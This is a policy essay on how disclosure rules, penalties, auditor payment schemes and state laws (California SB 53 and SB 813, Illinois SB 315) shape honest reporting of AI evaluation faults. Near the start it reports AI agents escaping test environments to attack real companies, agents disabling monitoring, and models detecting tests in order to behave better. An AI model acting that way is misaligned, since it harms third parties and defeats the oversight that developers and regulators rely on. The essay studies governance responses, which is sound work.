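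The connection itself looks like an honest mistake, since Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. Taking about three months to notice attacks on real companies is closer to carelessness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Anthropic also found other faulty test setups that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

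People disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that some observers praised its frankness. David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, replied, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it." Fifteen states then jointly demanded more transparency from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing it internally. This was presumably an honest error too, and OpenAI's critics will sometimes need the same tolerance that developers ask for.

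In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety.

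Some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. Bonta cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and its research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta then described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".

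Other companies' lawyers will have noticed this, and some will probably advise publishing less. But the suit is about the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the truth of its promises, and it would be strange if a company could avoid responsibility for either by publishing a report afterwards. The state also says OpenAI left detailed questions unanswered, so a company that reacts to the suit by disclosing less might give prosecutors another complaint.

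OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic's models also attacked real companies and no similar suit against Anthropic seems to have followed. But OpenAI's incident was much larger, and Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It would be careless to have missed the signs, but closer to reckless to have ignored them. The court has not ruled on any of this, though a trial could bring out the records needed to tell which happened.

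California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, which would barely matter to OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. It could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models and give up related profits.

While defending the dismissal of three safety researchers, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they would "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", according to Financial Express. The three researchers say they acted in good faith. With no written definition of a good-faith mistake and no outside judge, an employee can't know whether OpenAI would forgive a particular mistake.

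### Too much punishment, or too little

Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business argues that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide faults because reporting them automatically brought penalties or shutdowns. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz (2026) reports Laseter's view and that of his colleague Chris Parker, who compares AI faults to the product defects that lead to recalls. Like a manufacturer with a defective product, a developer with a faulty evaluation often knows about the problem before customers or regulators could find it.

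A developer that cares only about its own costs will disclose an error if:

cost of disclosing < chance that someone else finds it × cost of being caught

Suppose disclosing an error would cost the developer $20 million in lost business and legal trouble. If it stays silent, outsiders have a 10% chance of finding the error, and being caught would cost $100 million. The expected cost of silence is $10 million, so the developer stays silent. It would disclose if disclosure cost less than $10 million, if being caught cost more than $200 million, or if outsiders had more than a 20% chance of finding the error.

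Outside checks can therefore make developers more candid about errors that nobody has found yet, though critics aren't rewarded for this benefit. Leniency also works better with scrutiny, because a developer that expects gentle treatment but doesn't fear discovery gains little by confessing.

Harsh treatment of honest error also makes critics more cautious. If people assume that a wrong safety score means dishonesty, anyone who reports one is in effect accusing the developer of fraud. The developer will defend itself against that charge, and the critic will want proof of intent before publishing. Outsiders rarely see the internal records that contain such proof, so some critics will keep quiet about errors they could easily demonstrate. They would have less to fear if developers and readers regarded wrong results as a normal part of a young science.

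Forgiving everything would cause the opposite problem. A developer that faced no consequences for error would have little reason to spend money on careful tests. It could also answer any critic by calling the fault honest and leaving the published number unchanged, so the critic's work would be wasted.

A sensible compromise would forgive the original error but penalise a failure to correct it. Anyone can see whether a developer has corrected or explained a number within, say, 30 days of receiving solid evidence, so nobody would need to prove what its employees were thinking. Deliberate falsification would still need an investigation, but most disputes would never reach that stage. A critic could expect an answer without accusing anyone of misconduct.

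### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines' pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976 through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

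Pilots who report promptly also get some protection if the agency learns of a violation in another way. The agency still records the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that many people find it worth using.

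An equivalent for AI developers would probably not have protected OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which damaged another company and would count as an accident. It could have covered the faulty test setups at Anthropic that led to no break-in. Protection does the most good in cases like these, because outsiders are unlikely to discover them and other developers may be making the same mistake. Anthropic searched its own transcripts two days after OpenAI's announcement, which shows how quickly a warning can be useful.

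Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. A report from one of several hundred thousand pilots is difficult to trace, but anyone in the field could guess which of a handful of developers had written a detailed account of its agents' behaviour. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to want the system to work, because their own safety depends on it. For serious events, aviation doesn't rely on voluntary reports. Airlines must report accidents, and an independent federal board investigates them. AI has no comparable board and no general duty to report.

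### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53 treats some honest errors differently from deception. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not misrepresent whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

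Both conditions have to hold, so sincerity alone is no defence. A developer that honestly believed a score could still be liable if a basic check of the scoring script would have shown the score was wrong. This is stricter than the federal research rules, under which carelessness short of recklessness isn't misconduct. In the invented example, the developer would probably be safe reporting 4 failures in 200 if it had described its prompts accurately, but not if it had quietly discarded a dozen failures. If it had never checked its scoring script, its case would fall somewhere in between, and a court would have to decide, without a settled standard, how much checking was reasonable.

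The legislature added the exemption while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' objections. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Without the audits, the exemption is harder to apply, because an auditor's records would have helped show whether a statement was reasonable when the developer made it. The law requires a developer that redacts its published documents to keep the unredacted information for five years, but that wouldn't necessarily include run logs or transcripts that were never part of the documents.

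The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. In the earlier calculation, where an outsider had a 10% chance of finding the error, a single $1 million fine would add at most $100,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. The reputational damage from losing such a case would probably matter more.

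A common worry is that rules like this will lead companies to say as little as possible to avoid making false statements. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. But according to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards for those disclosures. A vague summary is hard to prove false and gives critics less to check.

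The exemption also applies only to SB 53's own ban. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is using against OpenAI, prohibits statements likely to mislead the public, and the state's courts don't require proof that the company meant to deceive. A developer could therefore satisfy SB 53's good-faith test and still face a suit over the same statement.

Critics can't sue under SB 53, since only the Attorney General can bring a case. US defamation law gives them some protection for honest errors, because a public figure must generally prove that a critic knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Large developers would often count as public figures in a dispute about AI safety. An outsider who had counted 16 failures could publish the result, send it to the Attorney General and leave the question of intent to that office, which can subpoena the logs.

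## Would different payers or legal duties give evaluators more reason to criticise?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access or fees does better if the developer likes its reports. In the earlier invented example, publishing a fault put $500,000 of a paid evaluator's future work at risk and left it $25,000 worse off than if it had stayed silent. Someone other than the developer could choose and pay the evaluator, or a law could require developers to have their systems assessed. Other industries have tried versions of both.

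### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their environmental audits. Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

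The formal rules seemed strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. At that price, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements.

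The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit visit.
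- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the new incentives, rather than better auditors, caused the improvement.

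Plants under the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Truthful audits would probably have reduced emissions much less if nobody had acted on them.

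Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the parts support one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients if plants could choose their auditors. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. A reform that copied only one part might do much less.

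Suppose a fund assigned work to the hypothetical AI evaluator, and this cut its chance of losing future contracts for publishing the fault from 25% to 5%. Its expected loss would fall from $125,000 to $25,000. With the $100,000 gain in reputation, the evaluator could expect to be $75,000 better off if it published.

Suppose instead that the developer still chooses the evaluator, but there is a 20% chance that someone repeats the test and finds the fault. If the evaluator would then lose a licence worth $500,000, staying silent has an expected cost of $100,000. That is more than the $25,000 net cost of publishing, so the evaluator publishes. On these figures, it would publish whenever the chance of a repeat test finding the fault was above 5%, so occasional repeat checks look like good value.

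### Auditors and rating agencies

The evidence from finance covers a much bigger industry but is less clear-cut. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Many securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

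Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that provide stronger evidence than these stories. One found that, within a single rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The other study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both results are what one would expect if fees influenced judgement.

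After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Companies still chose and paid their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so the approach that worked in Gujarat had little record outside an experiment.

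The restriction on other services is the easiest part to copy. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's tools is the obvious case for such a rule.

### Why AI is harder to audit than a chimney

The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same standard procedures as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap between the two sets of readings was good evidence of misreporting. But two competent evaluators can get different scores from the same AI model because one worked harder to draw out its abilities. If evaluators' pay depended on matching a repeat test, some would try to predict what the second team would do, and an evaluator with a better method could lose money for using it.

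The market for AI evaluation is also very small. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked across the 473 plants, so no single plant mattered much to an auditor. A few dozen organisations evaluate AI, and only a handful of developers build the most advanced models. Even with random assignment, an evaluator would assess the same developer again within a year or two, and the evaluator's staff might hope to work for that developer.

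Secrecy also makes repeat checks harder to arrange. A team repeating a safety evaluation may need an unreleased checkpoint and dangerous test material, whereas someone repeating a smoke reading needs access to the chimney. Each extra team given that material increases the risk of a leak. Government institutes might be the best candidates for repeat checks, since they already test some developers' models and don't depend on fees.

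AI safety evaluations have almost the same weakness as the plant audits. Plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. A model that detects a test can likewise behave better during it. Unannounced visits make this difficult for a plant manager, but unannounced tests wouldn't help if the model can detect a test from its contents.

### Who pays evaluators now

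METR refuses fees from the developers it evaluates and relies on donors, who have committed roughly $71 million. This removes the most direct reason to please a developer, though METR still needs developers to give it access. Donors can also have preferences about what gets tested. For instance, a foundation worried about AI takeover may be more willing to pay for tests of deception than for tests of medical advice. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

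Commercial evaluators can grow quickly because each new client pays for more staff, but a client that dislikes a report can take its next contract elsewhere. Government institutes avoid that problem because taxpayers fund them, but they are exposed to changes of government and budget limits. Kalkar and colleagues also mention salary caps, which are a serious handicap when the same people could work for a developer.

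Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

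The proposed fund would start with the Frontier Model Forum, and contributions would apparently be voluntary. A voluntary fund would stop a company from rewarding a particular assessor, but the company could still punish all of them by ceasing to contribute. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for about six years, which protects the board until the money runs low and the board needs Meta to contribute again.

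### A fund that developers can't leave

Kalkar and colleagues would solve this by making payment compulsory. Their design, published in November 2026, has the most detailed division of powers of any funding proposal for AI evaluation so far. It would work in roughly this order:

1. A law requires developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected workload, including how many models a developer has and how complex they are.
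2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as independent verification organizations, and for what kind of work. An evaluator qualified to test classroom tutors, for instance, couldn't automatically test hacking ability.
3. A separately governed administrator collects the fees. Neither developers nor evaluators have a role in running it.
4. Evaluators bid for an assessment by submitting a plan that specifies the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee first rejects inadequate bids and only then compares prices. The developer can object to the winner over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but can't pick a replacement.
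5. If the developer withholds evidence, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator can report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer can't pass by refusing to cooperate.
6. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work. The fee doesn't depend on a favourable result and doesn't rise with the number of faults.
7. The developer can correct a fault or dispute it. A second group of evaluators, with no part in the original assessment, reviews technical disputes.

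Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for replications, retests and incident investigations. Neither the developers who paid for it nor the original evaluator could veto its use. For anyone who wants replications, the reserve is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it would pay for checks that no developer has asked for and that academic journals are unlikely to reward.

The fund would do less for public criticism. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator assessed, the overall result and its limitations, plus anonymous findings pooled across many assessments. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack gave the public far more. An uninvited critic might have less to work from under the fund than under a good voluntary agreement, unless the law required more to be published.

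Kalkar and colleagues don't estimate the total cost, and most of the institutions they describe don't exist yet. They also belong to organisations that could do some of the work, such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence. That is a reason for lawmakers to set the budget themselves, but not an argument against separating the payer from the evaluator.

### Why paying for bad news can backfire

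*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) explains why paying evaluators for each fault they find may not lead to more criticism. It models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that copy whichever of their peers are doing best. An auditor can invest in good tools, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or do cheap work that catches none. Investing in good tools leaves the auditor one unit of money worse off. Companies see which type of auditor they have before deciding whether to be safe.

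Suppose the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. Many companies learn to be safe when their auditor is good and unsafe when it isn't. A good auditor then finds nothing and loses one unit, because the bounty doesn't reward it for preventing harm, while an auditor that doesn't invest in quality breaks even. Auditors stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

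Bova's alternative, "Vigilant Incentives", pays every auditor the 1.2 units and takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past it. With the same companies:

good auditor: −1 + 1.2 = 0.2

cheap auditor: 0 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 0

Investing in good tools is now worthwhile, provided the payment exceeds one unit, the amount the auditor loses by doing good work. But if companies stay unsafe whatever the auditor does, a good auditor keeps only 36% of the payment on average and ends up with about −0.57, so the scheme doesn't always get started.

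The same argument applies to a bounty for overturning developers' published results. If the threat of replication makes developers more careful, replicators will find less and earn less, even though they are doing their job. A fee for every competent replication avoids this. Gujarat's auditors also earned their flat fee whether or not they found a violation, and in the second year the bonus was for accuracy.

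Bova's scheme needs a government that can discover what the auditors missed. For a danger such as a biological weapon, the government would have to pay for repeat tests rather than wait for an attack to reveal the mistake. The scheme also penalises some honest failures, since even a good auditor in the model misses an unsafe company 40% of the time. An evaluator afraid of penalties could respond by warning about everything, which would make its warnings less useful. The positive effects also weaken when the model has only 10 AI companies, which is about the size of the real market for the most advanced AI.

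### What Illinois will require

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty starts in 2028 and covers developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

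These safeguards leave auditors' main incentive to be lenient in place, because a developer can pay the full fee for a harsh audit and hire someone else the next year. The act doesn't require repeat checks or periodic changes of auditor, or set up a register or licensing system that could exclude lenient auditors. Gujarat's original system was stricter in some respects but still produced false reports. It is also unclear whether an arrangement like Accenture's to promote a developer's tools would count as a financial interest.

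The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Like California's SB 53, it also requires a summary of risk assessments with each new model and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore argue that checking a number in a system card is part of the job. But the act doesn't tell auditors to rerun any test, and it grants access to "materials" without mentioning the ability to query a model.

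The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can bar them from taking notes. Within 30 days of getting the auditor's report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The auditor's working papers are exempt from freedom of information requests even if the state obtains them, so an outside critic can't use them to retrace the audit.

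An unfavourable audit doesn't stop a release. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework or makes a misleading statement, for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The act's whistleblower protections, like SB 53's, don't list the auditor among the people employees may safely tell.

### Voluntary schemes and federal proposals

In September 2026, California passed a law that lets the state approve evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. An organisation can lose its designation over a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or poor record-keeping. It may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses if they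 don't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the state on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but it need not report its findings.

An organisation that depends on this designation would have something to lose by being lenient, unlike Illinois's auditors. But California hasn't said how it would detect leniency, and the threat is weak unless someone repeats part of the organisation's work.

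A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' summary of the bill says an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against its own staff for whistleblowing. An auditor that breaks the rules can be removed from the registry, which Kalkar and colleagues say must be running by 2029.

California also considered giving certified developers an advantage in court. An early version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care if someone sued it over an injury, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. The change was an improvement because developers would have looked for whichever evaluator most easily gave out a certificate that could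 win lawsuits.

Connecticut's pilot offers companies a milder reward. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state may approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards, and companies that volunteer and pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Because the state chooses the organisations, it has some protection against evaluators competing to be lenient.

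At the federal level, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That would make it easier for evaluators to publish bad news, but it would also protect those who carelessly missed something. Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". Showing only that a developer's test was unreliable would not lead the government to act.

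Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when developers need an independent assessment. A developer that signs generally has to find outside evaluators for its riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries only where they would help to assess or reduce the risk.

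The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these, because it doesn't specify who would choose or pay the evaluators, what they could publish, or what would happen after a bad finding. Kalkar and colleagues fear that endorsing self-regulation in this way will devalue independent verification.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Kalkar and colleagues' fund |
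|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be assessed? | Highly polluting plants | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Developers and users of riskier AI systems |
| Who selects the evaluator? | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | A committee |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | The company may pay | Developers, through compulsory fees |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required | Not required | Yes, from a protected reserve |
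| Who sees the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The public, after redaction | No rule on publication | Full report to the developer and overseer, short statement to the public |
| What can follow a bad finding? | Fines or closure | A lawsuit, with fines up to $3 million per violation | Nothing automatic | Retesting, and action by a regulator or court |

Neither state law has the features that distinguished the Gujarat experiment from the system it replaced. Illinois's law is better on publication, which could matter a good deal because a redacted audit report gives uninvited critics something specific to dispute.

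### The case for a legal duty, and the objections

Under a legal duty, developers can't choose to invite scrutiny only when they expect a good result. The duty also gives evaluators other clients to fall back on, because every developer above the threshold needs an evaluator each year.

Critics of mandates worry that audits will turn into box-ticking. Illinois has made this fairly likely by having auditors check developers against frameworks the developers write themselves. Suppose one developer promises to test every major checkpoint for biological-weapons ability and misses two, while another promises only to test "as appropriate". The first has broken its framework and risks a fine, even though it may have done far more testing. After a few audits, lawyers at both companies will probably prefer the vaguer wording. A state could prevent some of this by setting minimum requirements for the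 tests, such as the number of attempts and the effort put into elicitation. Kalkar and colleagues warn that fixed checklists can also remove scientific rigour, so these requirements would need regular revision.

A shortage of qualified evaluators is a more immediate problem. California's Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's registry as premature because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The chamber represents businesses that would rather not have audits, but it is right about the standards. Kalkar and colleagues largely agree and support starting with what the state can already verify, such as staff expertise and record-keeping.

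A rough calculation suggests that staff numbers alone needn't rule out a mandate. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years. If ten developers each needed two assessments of that size a year, the work would occupy about 40 people full time, which seems achievable by 2028. But Apollo is looking only at whether models subvert the controls on them, and covering five such topics would take about 200 people with different skills. Leading developers also release a new model about every two months, by Kalkar and colleagues' figures, so assessing only the latest model every six months would miss two out of three.

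Mandates could also give more power to the companies they are supposed to restrain. California's agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have useful knowledge, and their companies have some reason to want strict rules for one another, but the companies also share an interest in tests that all of them can pass.

Evaluators may also think too much alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Miranda Bogen and others about a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' staff hold similar views about which risks matter. They argue that the focus on catastrophic risk reflects the developers' agenda and neglects common harms, such as unfair screening of job applicants. That is only partly convincing, because many people with no tie to a developer also worry most about catastrophe. But evaluators who share a developer's assumptions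 are less likely to question them, even if nobody is paying them to agree. A licensing body that approved only one kind of expert would make this worse. Assigning a second team with a different approach to some assessments would help, and would be easier than finding evaluators with no prior views.

The main objection to a legal duty to audit is that it doesn't reward anyone for challenging a developer's own tests. Suppose an Illinois auditor charges $300,000 and spends $200,000 checking the paperwork. Rerunning one important evaluation would cost another $40,000 and cut the auditor's profit from $100,000 to $60,000. If the rerun exposed a fault, the auditor might also lose the client. A rival that skipped the rerun could bid lower, and the developer would still meet its legal duty.

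Before the first audits, Illinois could require every auditor to repeat a few published results. The state would choose these results after publication, so that the developer couldn't prepare only those tests, and the developer would have to keep the relevant checkpoints and scoring scripts. Large developers already pay a fee to fund the act's administration, and a similar fee could fund the reruns. The auditor would earn the same whether it confirmed or refuted a result, and it couldn't undercut a rival by skipping the reruns. The published report would give the original and repeat scores and explain any difference, leaving out dangerous details. A developer could still hire a friendlier auditor the following year, so the state would also need to choose the auditor or have someone else repeat a sample of the auditor's work.
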